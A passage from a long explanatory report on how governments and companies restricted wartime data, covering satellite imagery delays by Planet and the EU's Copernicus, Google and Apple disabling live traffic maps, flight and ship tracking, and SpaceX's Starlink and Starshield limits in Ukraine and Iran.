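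Critics therefore suspect another motive. Lair guessed that embarrassment drove the indefinite hold, after public images exposed a strike on a girls' school and American losses. Bill Greer, a former Maxar project manager who co-founded the nonprofit satellite venture Common Space, told CJR he would like to believe the hold was meant to protect troops, but thought it was "more about restricting our own view of what's going on".

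The pattern of the limits gives some support both to the view that they were meant to protect troops and to the view that they were meant to avoid bad publicity. The first delay covered the states where American troops were under attack, and Apollo's restricted zones shrank when tension fell, as a plan to protect troops would suggest. But the July release showed damage that America and Israel had inflicted, while images of Iraq and Israel stayed restricted. Limits over Gaza and southern Lebanon are even harder to explain by the safety of American forces. Abdel-Ghani notes that the restricted areas included places where those forces are not officially stationed. Some officials may have feared for troops and others bad publicity, but the request came without written reasons, so nobody had to say which.

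### What Iran could see without American companies

Chinese companies published pictures of American forces before the war began and after Planet had closed its archive. On 30 January the Chinese newspaper Global Times printed detailed images of American aircraft and ships gathering in the Middle East. The images came from MizarVision, a Chinese firm that uses AI to analyse openly available satellite imagery. Breaking Defense reported that MizarVision was still posting pictures of American forces in early April. On 8 May the United States sanctioned three Chinese firms, including MizarVision, for providing satellite imagery to Iran. Another of the three had built and launched a satellite that Iran acquired in 2024, according to a Financial Times investigation that CJR cites.

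Those sanctions also show the limits of relying on requests. When the US government licensed and paid a company, it could ask that company to stop selling images. It could only punish a Chinese supplier after the images had circulated.

Iran also had its own satellite images, and released pictures of more than a hundred strikes on sites controlled by the United States and its partners. Washington Post reporters laid these over older Planet pictures and lower-resolution images from Copernicus, the European Union's satellite programme, and found that the Iranian images appeared genuine. Evan Hill, who worked on the investigation, concluded that Iran had "actually quite good targeting of their own". Several outlets also reported that Russia was giving Iran targeting data.

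The lack of public evidence that Iran used American commercial images is only limited evidence that it did not, since any traces of a purchase would be held by sellers, middlemen and intelligence agencies, who seldom publish them. The evidence about substitutes is better, because reporters could examine some of the pictures Iran had, which were sharp enough to identify damage to individual structures. The American hold on images therefore probably did little to limit what Iran could learn about fixed targets. It may have mattered more where timing was important, because no other commercial operator matches Planet's daily coverage. Iran's own satellites and its suppliers might have missed a change that a daily picture would have caught.

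European firms kept selling images to everyone else. Unlike the French company Spot Image in 2001, Airbus continued to sell images of damage in Iran and nearby countries, for a few hundred dollars each. It would not tell Breaking Defense whether it had delayed or blurred any of them. Buyers also turned to resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany.

Besides journalists, the new customers included energy traders, insurers and shipping firms that wanted to know which tankers were moving through the Strait of Hormuz, the passage for about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. Iran had blocked the strait, and by 29 March as many as 97 per cent of the vessels still passing through had switched off their tracking transponders, according to Kuva Space, a Finnish imaging firm. Antoine Rostand, who runs the French analysis company Kayrros, told SpaceNews that the sudden loss of American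 images was "a shock for everybody". Some of Planet's business clients were furious, according to Hvylya's summary of The Economist.

The hold on images moved some trade to foreign sellers. Paying customers could still see much the same thing, but more slowly and at a higher price. Small newsrooms and human rights groups had relied on a subscription with worldwide coverage and had the least money to replace it.

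### Minab and the damage to American bases

On 28 February, the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab and killed about 175 people, most of them children. President Trump denied that the United States was responsible. Foreign reporters could not reach the site. Teams at the BBC, Bellingcat, the New York Times and the Washington Post used satellite pictures to show that a precision weapon had struck the school, and videos to identify the weapon as probably an American Tomahawk missile. The BBC's team used Planet's sharpest pictures to examine the strikes on both the school and the military base next door.

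News organisations later reported that an American military investigation had reached the same conclusion. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) reports that finding and quotes Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, who had said earlier that open sources were "not the place to determine what did or did not happen".

Journalists could investigate the Minab strike because it came before the restrictions. Planet's first delay left out Iran, and the fourteen-day delay began more than a week after the missile hit. If the April policy had been in force on 28 February, reporters would have had the videos but would have needed Planet's permission, or another supplier, to get satellite images. Carlos Gonzalez, Bellingcat's head of research, said a delay mainly affects "the level of certainty we can achieve quickly". His team can still work with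 older images and other sources, but has to qualify its findings until newer images arrive.

Reporters covering the strikes on American bases, by contrast, had to work around limits that were already in place. The Washington Post counted 217 structures and eleven pieces of equipment that Iran had damaged or destroyed at fifteen American military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged. Its reporters started with Iran's pictures and checked them against older Planet images. In a separate search of Planet's archive, they also found ten damaged structures that Iran's pictures did not show.

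The hold on Planet's recent images delayed what Americans could learn about damage to their own bases and made it less precise. It did not keep the damage secret from Iran, which had caused and photographed it. Iran's government became a main source for the public record of American losses, and reporters had to spend time establishing that it had not doctored the images. With Planet's recent pictures, Hill's team could have worked more precisely and with full confidence in the evidence.

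Other losses are harder to count, since nobody can list the events that went unseen. Reporters told CJR they had been unable to do stories on weapons, troop positions and damage. Bellingcat had used Planet's frequent images to follow ships carrying stolen grain, which often switch off or fake their tracking signals. Occasional images from other sellers are not enough to follow a moving ship in the same way. Emily Tripp, who directs the conflict monitor Airwars, worried that expensive imagery was becoming necessary for a report of harm to be believed.

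Bellingcat used free European radar data from Copernicus to map damage across Iran and the Gulf. The analyst Ollie Ballinger had built a similar tool in 2023 to follow destruction in Gaza, combining free European images with sharp American ones. Investigators can often tell from the free images alone that a building was destroyed, but they have difficulty identifying the building or the weapon that hit it, and both matter in a war crimes inquiry.

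The satellite pictures of Iran were still useful when they became available again in July. Videos had already shown that the United States and Israel had hit many of the sites, but BBC analysts could now judge how bad the damage was. At one base south of the city of Isfahan, they found more than 60 structures destroyed or seriously damaged. They also saw craters on the runways at Bushehr, some already filled. The pictures can support a history of the war, but they came too late for anyone who had to decide in April whether to believe an official claim.

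### Europe's twenty-four hours

American officials also sought to delay images from Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation programme, which they neither licensed nor paid. Copernicus normally releases images from its Sentinel satellites within hours, free of charge. On 26 May the United States asked Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, to delay images of part of the Gulf of Oman by 24 hours. The request covered both Sentinel-2, which takes optical pictures, and Sentinel-1, whose radar works at night and through cloud.

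The member states took seven weeks to reply. A committee of their ambassadors backed the delay to the images on 10 June, and the governments adopted it on 13 July. The delay was meant to stop other states or armed groups from using the images against the interests of the Union or its allies. Council of the EU's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026) lists who had asked, the reason for agreeing, the satellites affected and the coordinates, but contains no end date.

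The corners listed in its annex enclose roughly 105,000 square kilometres of open sea, about 450 kilometres across. Sentinel-2 records details about ten metres wide, so an aircraft carrier more than 300 metres long appears as a streak about thirty pixels long, which is enough to find it. A ship at 15 knots, a moderate speed for a warship, covers about 670 kilometres in a day and could have left the zone before the image was released. A 24-hour delay is therefore well suited to hiding the current position of a moving ship, and it has little effect on most civilian users of the images.

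The EU's decision to delay the images was public for two weeks. At the end of July the EU published a correction that declared the decision null and void, and removed it from the record, but kept the delay in place. In *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank*, Williams (2026) compared when the satellites took each picture with when it became available, and found late images over the Gulf of Oman from 15 July onwards. The late images covered a larger area than the decision had set out.

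Williams also found that satellite images of the eastern Mediterranean had been published 24 hours late since 28 March, a delay the EU had never announced. The affected area included all of Gaza and parts of Israel and the West Bank. In October, when the Israeli army demolished homes in Hebron, a satellite photographed the city on the 26th, but images of its western half came out only the next day. A spokesperson told Bellingcat that the delay was a response to threats from the Iran war and had nothing to do with events in Gaza. The spokesperson declined to comment on whether American ships in the area were the reason.

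The EU, too, had taken such a measure before. In 2025 Hunterbrook's *EU Restricts Public Access to Satellite Imagery Over Red Sea* reported delays of 24 to 48 hours for images of the area during an American campaign against the Houthi forces in Yemen. Yet in July 2026 EU officials would not say whether they had delayed images before, according to InternetUA's *ЄС відклав оприлюднення супутникових знімків Близького Сходу через запит США* (2026).

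The secrecy misled people who depended on the data. In May Rostand had praised Copernicus to SpaceNews because it "kept operating with no restrictions". That was true of the Strait of Hormuz, but the delay over the eastern Mediterranean had already been in place for seven weeks. The European Commission admitted to "restrictive measures" only after Bellingcat's report, according to AFP's *L’UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026). It would not confirm which areas were affected, and a spokesperson said that such procedures stay secret unless the member states decide otherwise.

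Planet, a company with defence contracts, was more open than the EU, a public body. Planet told its customers about each step within a day or two, while the EU kept one delay quiet for seven months. But the EU's restriction was more proportionate. It delayed images by a day, while Planet withheld them for months. All 27 governments also had to agree, so no one person could lengthen the delay.

### A plan for companies with contracts

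The House Intelligence Committee has sought firmer control than a request allows. A provision connected with its July 2026 intelligence bill asks the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate commercial imaging companies. Abdel-Ghani describes it as aimed at firms with government contracts. NEWSru.co.il describes a plan for the whole industry, starting with those firms, and reports that supporters expect it to tighten government control over the companies' worldwide sales. In early December the provision was still only a request for a plan, which does not itself require companies to do anything.

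The link to contracts matters because the 2020 licence rules exempted many satellites from limited-operations directives. The government could still restrict those satellites by writing a condition into a contract, and a company that wanted its business would have little choice but to accept. If the terms were public, the condition would also be easier to see than a private request by phone.

Kevin O'Connell, who directed the Office of Space Commerce when the 2020 rules came out, said China could easily supply pictures of the same places.

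## Live traffic and map data in Ukraine, Israel and Gaza

Google and Apple had a better chance than Planet of keeping information from an enemy. Only a company with a very large number of users can make a live traffic map, whereas a Chinese satellite firm can photograph the same airbase as an American firm. Google runs two popular traffic maps, Google Maps and Waze, and Apple runs another. If both companies stop showing traffic in a war zone, an enemy cannot easily buy the same map elsewhere.

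### How phones draw a traffic map

Google colours the roads on its traffic layer using anonymised location data from moving Android phones, according to Silicon UK's *Google Disables Ukraine Live Traffic Data*. Broadly, software compares the phones' speed on a stretch of road with the usual speed there. If cars normally travel at 80 kilometres an hour and the phones are now moving at 10, the road turns red. Google also uses data from phones that stay inside a shop or restaurant to show how busy the place is.

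At about 3:15 a.m. local time on 24 February 2022, Jeffrey Lewis and a small team of assistants and students noticed a traffic jam on the road from Belgorod, in Russia, to the Ukrainian border, Business Insider reported. Lewis studies nonproliferation at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California. The traffic data didn't show the cause of the jam, but the team could explain it because they already had a radar image from Capella Space of a large Russian unit south of Belgorod. The jam began exactly where they had seen the unit's armour the day before. "Someone's on the move," Lewis tweeted.

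In Vice's *Google Maps Live Traffic Showed the Russian Invasion of Ukraine*, Lewis said his team were probably the first people to see the invasion. Vice wrote that Vladimir Putin had announced the "special military operation" hours earlier, but Putin's speech aired shortly before 6 a.m. Moscow time, which is also Belgorod's local time, so the traffic jam came first.

BGR's *Google Maps Live Traffic Data Was Disabled To Protect Ukraine Citizens* points out that the signal may have come from the phones of other people stuck in the traffic rather than from Russian soldiers. An army that takes away its soldiers' phones can still appear on the map because it slows down other traffic.

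### Ukraine, February 2022

On 27 February 2022, three days after the invasion began, Google confirmed that it had switched off live traffic data and information on how busy places were in Ukraine. *Google temporarily disables Google Maps live traffic data in Ukraine* (Culliford, 2022) reported that the change applied worldwide. Google said it had acted for the safety of local communities after consulting sources that included regional authorities. It did not say whether the step was its own idea or a response to a request.

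According to Engadget's *Google disables Maps live traffic in Ukraine following Russian invasion*, live traffic data remained available during turn-by-turn navigation, so drivers lost little. Google called the removal of the live traffic layer temporary but set no end date, and it is unclear whether or when the layer returned.

The announced measure would not have hidden the Belgorod jam, which was on the Russian side of the border. It was useful inside Ukraine, where the traffic layer could have helped Russian forces find Ukrainian units or crowds leaving a city. The measure also hid the movements of Russian columns on Ukrainian roads from anyone trying to track them as Lewis had.

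### Israel and Gaza, October 2023

Google also disabled live traffic data in Israel, about two weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October and a day or so after Planet had restricted its sharpest images of Gaza. *Google Maps, Waze disable live traffic data in Israel* (Morris, 2023) reported the change on 24 October, when many people expected a ground invasion of Gaza to begin any day. Google made this change before the invasion, whereas in Ukraine it had disabled the data after the armoured columns were already moving. The earlier timing gave the attacking army more protection.

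Google Maps seems to have lost its traffic data across Israel, while Waze, which Google also owns, still worked in Tel Aviv and other places, according to 9to5Google. Where Waze had changed, drivers saw a notice that the app would not display jams, alerts or other drivers because of the security situation. Apple switched off live traffic in Israel and Gaza soon afterwards.

Reports agree that the Israeli military asked for the change, but they cite different evidence. 9to5Google wrote that Google had confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Engadget's *Apple and Google disable live traffic maps in Israel and Gaza* attributed the claim to one of Bloomberg's sources. Gizmodo's *Apple Disables Maps Features in Israel and Gaza* relied on a report in The Hill that the military had made a similar request to Apple. None of these accounts mentions a legal order. Most likely, the army pressed both companies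 informally shortly before invading, and they complied within days of each other.

Concern about troops was only part of the reason. CTech's *Waze and Google maps disable real-time traffic reports in Israel* argued that live data on where civilians were gathering was dangerous when an armed group was seeking them out. That argument applies more strongly to busyness data than to traffic data, since a crowded shopping centre is a fixed target with a public address.

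Google and Apple do not appear to have removed traffic data in this way during the Iran war of 2026. Google's coloured traffic lines disappeared for many users in late July, but *It's not just you* (Siddiqui, 2026) traced this to a display bug on phones and desktop browsers. Route calculations and road closures still worked, so users had much the same service that Google had deliberately left Ukrainian and Israeli drivers.

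### Ukraine's complaint about old pictures

In November 2024 Ukraine complained about a different part of Google Maps, its satellite images, which Google had updated on 12 October. On 3 November Andrii Kovalenko, who heads the Centre for Countering Disinformation at Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council, said the new images showed Ukrainian military positions. He added that Russians were "actively circulating these images", Kyiv Post reported.

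Kovalenko did not name any location or type of equipment, though some later accounts say the pictures exposed air-defence sites. According to The Record, he mentioned air defence as an example of what such images could reveal.

Google replied that the images were more than a year old and came from widely available sources. "We intentionally do not publish recent imagery of conflict areas," it told the Ukrainian press (Kryzhnyi, 2024, *Google reacts to images with Ukraine's defence infrastructure appearing on Google Maps*). Google therefore had its own standing rule, with a delay far longer than Planet's fourteen days. Such a delay helps protect a mobile missile launcher but does little for a bunker or a radar station.

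Kovalenko accused Google of acting only after the matter became public, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Google agrees to remove images of Ukrainian military infrastructure* (2024). United24 Media reported in *Ukraine slams Google over Google Maps update exposing sensitive military locations* that his centre had already discussed faster responses with Google that September. On 7 November, four days after the public complaint and 26 days after the update, he announced that the military sites no longer appeared (Kryzhnyi, 2024, *Google removes Ukrainian military infrastructure from its maps*). Anyone who had saved the images still had them, and the original suppliers were presumably still selling them.

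### Planes and ships that announce themselves

Flight-tracking sites show information similar to a traffic layer's, but they collect it from public radio signals. Most airliners and many military aircraft carry a transponder that broadcasts their position through a system called ADS-B, which anyone with fairly simple equipment can pick up. In 2022 the Swedish site Flightradar24 had about 34,000 receivers, most of them run by volunteers, according to ABS-CBN's *Flight tracking exposure irks billionaires and baddies*.

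Dan Streufert, founder of the American site ADS-B Exchange, said in the same report that the site got dozens of removal requests a year and had not acted on any of them. "I don't want to be the arbiter of who's right and who's wrong," he said. Other trackers do remove an aircraft when its owner asks, according to GIJN, but newer sites such as adsb.fi promise unfiltered access. An aircraft removed from one site therefore remains visible on another.

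The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs its own scheme for hiding aircraft, with a separate route for military requests. The FAA's *Limiting Aircraft Data Displayed (LADD)* explains that the scheme works through companies that receive the agency's data feed, so it does not bind a site that relies on its volunteers' receivers. The agency updates the list once a month, which is less suitable for an air force preparing for war than for a private jet owner.

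None of the well-known flight trackers appears to have blanked out a war zone as Google did. Flightradar24 even published its own analysis, *Rzeszów*, of the aircraft that used the Polish airport through which weapons reach Ukraine. Euronews (2026) reported that 25 million people followed flights on the site over three days early in the Iran war. In June 2026 the site still showed an American refuelling aircraft that had left Tel Aviv and was crossing the United Arab Emirates, according to bne IntelliNews' *US Stratotanker from Tel Aviv over Gulf* (2026).

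Israel Hayom (2026) reported that an unnamed senior US Air Force official at a 2023 conference called open flight tracking "a direct threat" to military operations. But air forces can counter it themselves by switching off their aircraft's transponders, and Flightradar24 says military aircraft appear on its site "because they want to." Its *Following the fuel* describes how the United States used transponders selectively during its strikes on Iran in June 2025. Users watched refuelling aircraft fly west from Missouri, apparently to meet B-2 bombers, and the lead aircraft became the most tracked flight in the world. Meanwhile, seven B-2s flew east with their transponders off.

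Flight trackers faced less pressure than Google because a bomber crew can disappear from Flightradar24 by switching off its transponder, whereas a driver in Kharkiv could not switch off Google's traffic layer. The crew's control is limited, since it may leave the transponder on for safety in crowded airspace, and the pattern of supply flights into one airport can reveal plans that no single flight does.

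Ships also broadcast their positions, through the automatic identification system (AIS). To prevent collisions, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, required AIS on all larger ships on international voyages by the end of 2004. That December, its safety committee condemned the online publication of AIS data as a danger to ships and ports, but could only urge governments to discourage it, according to IMO's *AIS transponders*. Commercial trackers kept publishing the data. MarineTraffic was still showing ships near the Strait of Hormuz in March 2026, when *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reported the tracker's finding that someone was faking vessels' positions there.

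As with aircraft, withholding ships' positions was effective when done on board. In October 2024, after Russian strikes on Ukrainian ports, new guidance told captains to turn off AIS, which broadcasts a ship's position, in the Black Sea corridor and while berthed at Odesa and two neighbouring ports. In November every call at the deep-sea ports was made without a signal, according to Kuehne+Nagel's *Ukraine’s maritime trade forced offline by Russian aggression*. Captains near Hormuz also turned off AIS in 2026 to avoid attack, according to Insurance Journal's *Ships’ Signals Go Haywire as Hormuz Strait Tensions Escalate* (2026).

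A ship that switches off its AIS signal disappears from tracking websites, but satellites can still see it. Fortune's *The Strait of Hormuz is a data problem* (2026) described seven very large tankers off Iran's coast that satellites had photographed although they sent no signal. Switching off AIS also removes the protection against collisions that the IMO introduced it to provide.

In June 2026, Russia asked the IMO to limit the use of AIS data to safe navigation and rescue. The request followed several seizures of and attacks on Russia-linked ships, according to Lloyd's List's *Stop abusing AIS data, Russia tells IMO*. Ukraine opposed it, although AIS silence had protected ships at Ukraine's own ports. It argued that existing rules already allowed for exceptional dangers and that Russia wanted to hide its "shadow fleet", the tankers that carry its oil to evade sanctions (Peachey, 2026,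 *Ukraine warns against plans to 'shield shadow fleet from scrutiny'*).

### What hiding the display achieves

Google and Apple hid the live traffic display but kept collecting the data. In Israel, Google said it still used live traffic to choose routes and estimate arrival times, so users could still infer congestion from travel times. Suppose a 30-kilometre road normally takes half an hour. If the app now gives 75 minutes, anyone who asks for directions can work out that the average speed has fallen from 60 to 24 kilometres an hour. Lewis's team already knew where the Russian armour was, so a query about that one road might have been enough for them.

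The removal does make it harder to search a whole country for something unexpected. The coloured layer shows every road at a glance. Without it, checking 1,000 roads every ten minutes would take 144,000 requests a day. A program could send that many, but Google would have a fair chance of noticing. In Ukraine the remaining access may have been more limited, because Engadget describes the live data as available only during navigation.

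Live traffic data is also well suited to being withheld because it goes out of date within hours, and Google can restore the display as easily as it removed it. The Ukrainian satellite images stayed useful for longer, and people had already copied them.

It is harder to show that the removals prevented any harm. The companies named no attack that the traffic layer had assisted, and the best-documented use of it in either war was by Lewis, a researcher who wanted to warn people. Russia had satellites and drones to find Ukrainian columns, but Hamas had far fewer ways to watch the roads of southern Israel, so a free traffic map was probably worth more to it.

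Some governments worry more about who holds the data than about who can see it. In October 2026 Malaysia barred government staff from using Waze after its prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said the app's assets in Israel raised security concerns, the Palestinian press agency Safa reported. Iraq's communications minister proposed a nationwide ban and suggested alternatives such as Google Maps, according to *Iraq to ban Waze navigation app over Israeli links* (Mahmoud, 2026). Google owns both apps, so switching to Google Maps would have left Iraqi drivers' data with the same company. Later that month the head of Iraq's media and communications regulator ruled out the ban because it would mean ending all dealings with Google, the Iraqi news agency Noon reported.

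Phones also reveal their location to other companies, some of which sell it. The Financial Times' *US military smartphones targeted through roaming and ad tech* (2026) cites a US official who said that people linked to Iran were believed to have used commercial advertising databases to track phones in Iraqi Kurdistan during the war. One of the newspaper's sources said the suspected aim was to identify hotels where American government staff and contractors were staying. US Central Command told Congress in April that it had received several reports of adversaries using commercial location data against its personnel, although an American official denied that such tracking played a significant part in attacks.

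A traffic layer shows only crowds and speeds, but an advertising database can be used to track a single phone from a base to a hotel. Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman from North Carolina, has proposed legislation to stop technology companies from selling data about government employees. Google's and Apple's decisions to hide their traffic maps did not affect such sales.

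## Starlink, mobile roaming and telecom network data

Telecom companies mostly sell connections, so in these wars they usually withheld a service, not a document. Drones send video and artillery crews receive coordinates over these connections, so a company that cuts one withholds targeting data when it is needed. A telecom company can end a service in seconds, while a satellite firm can't recall a picture it has sold. A telecom company can also see roughly where its users are, and can refuse service in one district while serving the next.

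### How SpaceX limits Starlink

Starlink is the satellite internet network of SpaceX, the American rocket company that Elon Musk runs. It had about 11,000 satellites in November 2026, according to *Iran Used Elon Musk's Starlink to Attack US Forces* (Paoletto, 2026). A customer's terminal, a flat dish, finds its position by GPS and reports it to the network. SpaceX divides the ground into hexagonal cells and can switch service on or off in each one, which is called geofencing.

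SpaceX can also set limits by terminal. Each dish has its own identifier, so the company can block one that Russian troops have captured, or serve only the dishes on an approved list. A third method is to cut the connection when a dish moves faster than a set speed. Speed gives a rough indication of how a dish is being used, since a dish at a command post stands still, a truck seldom exceeds 90 kilometres an hour and many attack drones fly much faster.

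Area limits are the least precise of these tools near a front line, because both armies are in the same cells. When the line moves, troops who advance into a blocked cell also lose their connection until SpaceX updates the map.

### Crimea, September 2022

SpaceX switched on Starlink in Ukraine within days of Russia's February 2022 invasion, at a Ukrainian minister's request, and gave the country many free terminals. That September, Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with naval drones steered over Starlink.

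In his biography of Musk, published a year later, Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off coverage near Crimea as the drones approached. Musk replied that he had not disabled anything but had refused an emergency request to extend the service to Sevastopol (Snopes, 2023). Isaacson then wrote that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed coverage reached Crimea, and a day later he accepted responsibility for the error in his book (Fortune, 2023).

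The correction leaves unclear whether Starlink coverage near Crimea had been disabled before the attack or never enabled. Jalopnik's *Musk Turned Off Starlink In Crimea Before Ukraine Attack On Russia* reproduces the note that the Washington Post added to its excerpt from the book. According to the note, Musk had "already disabled" coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast before the attack began. Isaacson himself clarified that nobody had enabled it there. In either case, the Ukrainians apparently learned of the boundary only when they tried to cross it.

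Musk made the decision and said publicly that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war and conflict escalation". He also feared that Russia would respond with nuclear weapons. He later said that American sanctions on Crimea barred SpaceX from providing service there without government approval, which the company did not have. If so, he could not lawfully have agreed immediately, but he could have asked Washington for approval.

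According to a second article in Fortune (2023), SpaceX had no military contract for the service at the time. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the US Air Force, suggested in response to the episode that future contracts might have to state explicitly that the military could use its purchases in war.

### Kherson, the same month

In July 2025 Reuters reported a more serious event from the same weeks. Three people familiar with the order said Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, a southern region that Ukrainian troops were trying to retake (relayed in Deccan Herald, *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory*, 2025). Engineers deactivated at least a hundred terminals, according to Brovko's summary of the report, *Elon Musk ordered Starlink to be turned off*.

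Musk had declined to extend Starlink coverage at Sevastopol, but in Kherson, on this account, he withdrew coverage that soldiers were using in battle. Surveillance drones lost their connection and artillery units struggled to find targets. A Ukrainian military official told Reuters that the plan to encircle Russian forces at the town of Beryslav "stalled entirely", according to Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022*. Ukraine still took Beryslav and the city of Kherson that autumn.

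Reuters' sources said the motive was fear of nuclear escalation, and a former White House official said some American officials had shared that fear. Ukrainska Pravda's *Musk switched off Starlink during Ukrainian counteroffensive in Kherson Oblast in 2022* (2025) counters with a March 2024 post in which Musk wrote, "We would never do such a thing", but he posted it more than a year before the Reuters report, so it doesn't answer the specific allegation. SpaceX called the Reuters story inaccurate when it appeared, without saying what was wrong.

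Ukrainian soldiers complained of Starlink outages at the time, and the Financial Times reported in October 2022 that these occurred as troops entered newly recaptured areas. One explanation then was that SpaceX was blocking service in Russian-held areas and had not restored it quickly enough as Ukrainian troops advanced. That would explain the outages without any order to stop an offensive. However, three people say they knew of such an order, though none spoke on the record. SpaceX has not published its coverage maps for those weeks.

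### Drone limits and the Pentagon contract

SpaceX turned its reluctance into a general policy in February 2023. Gwynne Shotwell, the company's president, said SpaceX had never intended Starlink as a weapon and had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of it to control drones. She accepted its use for military communications but not in attacks. The company did not publish the technical limits.

The Pentagon confirmed in June 2023 that it had bought Starlink service for Ukraine but did not disclose the terms. SpaceX had by then introduced Starshield, a government version that uses the same satellites. Isaacson wrote that selling Starshield to the military let the government decide how to use it in Ukraine and elsewhere. On paper, the contract moved that decision from Musk to the government.

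The commercial service's terms still describe Starlink as "not designed or intended for use with or in offensive or defensive weaponry". Musk has described the rule more loosely, as a limit to "civilian or defensive use" (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes*). His wording permits interceptor drones, which shoot down attacking drones, but the written terms do not.

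He says he is concerned about the safety of the satellites. In October 2026 he argued that Starlink could serve military infrastructure but not "unequivocally offensive strikes", because these would make the network "fair game" for an enemy. Paoletto quotes his warning that debris from destroyed satellites could make space unusable. A company that withholds a service for that reason is protecting its own property as well as its customers.

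### Registering terminals to shut out Russia

Russian forces had meanwhile obtained Starlink terminals through middlemen, as Ukraine's military intelligence service had said by early 2024. Musk replied then that, to the best of SpaceX's knowledge, it had sold none to Russia directly or indirectly. SpaceX could not solve the problem by blocking Starlink throughout occupied Ukraine, because Ukrainian units operated there too.

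In January 2026, after Ukraine found Starlink terminals on Russian attack drones, Mykhailo Fedorov, by then defence minister, asked SpaceX for help. The company first stopped terminals from working above a certain speed, which also affected Ukrainian drones. In early February, Ukraine and SpaceX moved to an approved list. Ukrainian civilians, businesses and military units registered their terminals with the government, and SpaceX cut off unregistered ones.

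Russian units reported widespread loss of communications within days, and Ukrainian forces retook some ground in the south-east later that month. It is unclear how much the cut-off contributed to those gains. Some Ukrainian units also lost service because their terminals, bought by volunteers, had not been put on the list. Such a list is vulnerable to false registration, and Ukrainian officials warned that Russians were pressing the families of prisoners of war to register terminals for Russian use.

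Of SpaceX's limits, this one most clearly denied service to its intended targets. Ukraine's government knew who the legitimate users were, and SpaceX could enforce the list from its own network. Russia also lacked a good substitute, since no other satellite network offered comparable speed through small, cheap dishes.

### Who slowed Ukraine's Starshield in 2026

Musk and the American government disputed who controlled Starshield, SpaceX's military service. On the night of 13 October 2026, Ukrainian military terminals on fast-moving drones began to lose their connection, according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026). By 15 October they worked again, but only at speeds up to 160 kilometres an hour. Russia's Shahed attack drones cruise at about 180, so an interceptor that depended on the link could no longer catch one from behind.

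Two American officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order to limit Starshield for Ukraine had come from inside the White House. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), the Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, described a message telling Defense Department leaders that the service needed to be slowed. A senior Ukrainian official said Kyiv had heard the same when it called Washington. Relations were bad at the time. American negotiators had complained on 9 October that Ukraine was still striking Russian oil refineries, and officials had threatened to stop sharing warnings of Russian missile launches.

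Musk said that the US government owns and controls Starshield and that the military and, ultimately, the president decide any limits on speed. The official denials were narrower or vaguer than his statement. A senior official said that the president had made no such request, which does not rule out a request from someone else in the White House. *Elon Musk's SpaceX faces funding threat over Ukraine satellite dispute* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said nobody in the White House had ordered a slowdown and that it "sort of happened". The White House called the slowdown a technical malfunction.

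The evidence favours a White House order. CNN later reported, citing a source familiar with the discussions, that SpaceX executives and defence officials had privately told some lawmakers that there was one. Everyone who describes the order is anonymous, and several have an interest in blaming somebody else. But the fault began overnight, applied above a particular speed and came back as a round limit of 100 miles an hour, which looks more like a setting than a breakdown.

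If the White House ordered the slowdown, SpaceX did not withhold service voluntarily, and the case resembles the government's suspension of Ukraine's access to American-bought satellite images in March 2025. If SpaceX acted alone, it changed a government contract without permission.

Ukrainian officials said the limits ended on 24 October, after ten days. On the same day Musk announced a separate restriction on the commercial service. He accused Ukraine's military of using it for attack drones and said the "loophole" had been closed the previous week. Serhii Beskrestnov, a defence technology adviser to President Volodymyr Zelensky, replied that commercial terminals in Ukraine already stopped working on drones at 70 to 90 kilometres an hour and did not work in Russia at all. ABC News' *Ukraine disputes Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms of service* (2026) quotes him as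 saying that Ukraine "physically cannot" use them for medium- and long-range strikes. Slow drones near the front could still fit Musk's description.

The limits on Starshield returned in November. Zelensky said on the 12th that they covered the entire front line and the Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine, and again set a maximum speed of 161 kilometres an hour, according to Reuters' *Zelenskiy says Starshield speed limited again, hampering Ukraine's defences* (2026). He objected to the boundary as well as the speed, arguing that special limits in occupied territory partly recognised it as not Ukrainian. SpaceX denied introducing new restrictions. On 24 November, about two weeks after the limits began, Zelensky said they were still in force, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *SpaceX still restricting Starshield for Ukrainian forces, undermining air defense* (2026).

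Nobody who could compel an answer had obtained one by then. Nine senators from both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate, but he declined, calling it a contractual matter for the Air Force and the Space Force, according to ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026). Jim Himes, the Democrat due to take over the House Intelligence Committee in January 2027, threatened SpaceX's funding because, he said, the company had not given his staff a substantive reply. He wrote that his committee could not fund "government systems that the government will not fully control".

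That threat is harder to carry out than one against Planet. The Pentagon can buy satellite images from other firms, but it depends on SpaceX for both launches and communications, so cutting the company's funding might damage the Pentagon's own operations.

### Iran's use of Starlink

On 28 November 2026 the Washington Post reported that Iran had used Starlink in attacks on American forces after the war began in February. Two people familiar with discussions inside SpaceX said Musk was enraged to learn of two unauthorised uses, which his team had linked to Iran's efforts against US forces. Four other sources confirmed to the newspaper that Iran had used the network in its military campaign, Paoletto wrote. A classified update sent to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, over the summer described Iranian use for command and control and to oversee attack drones, according to The Jerusalem Post's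 *Iran reportedly used Musk's Starlink to support attacks on US forces*.

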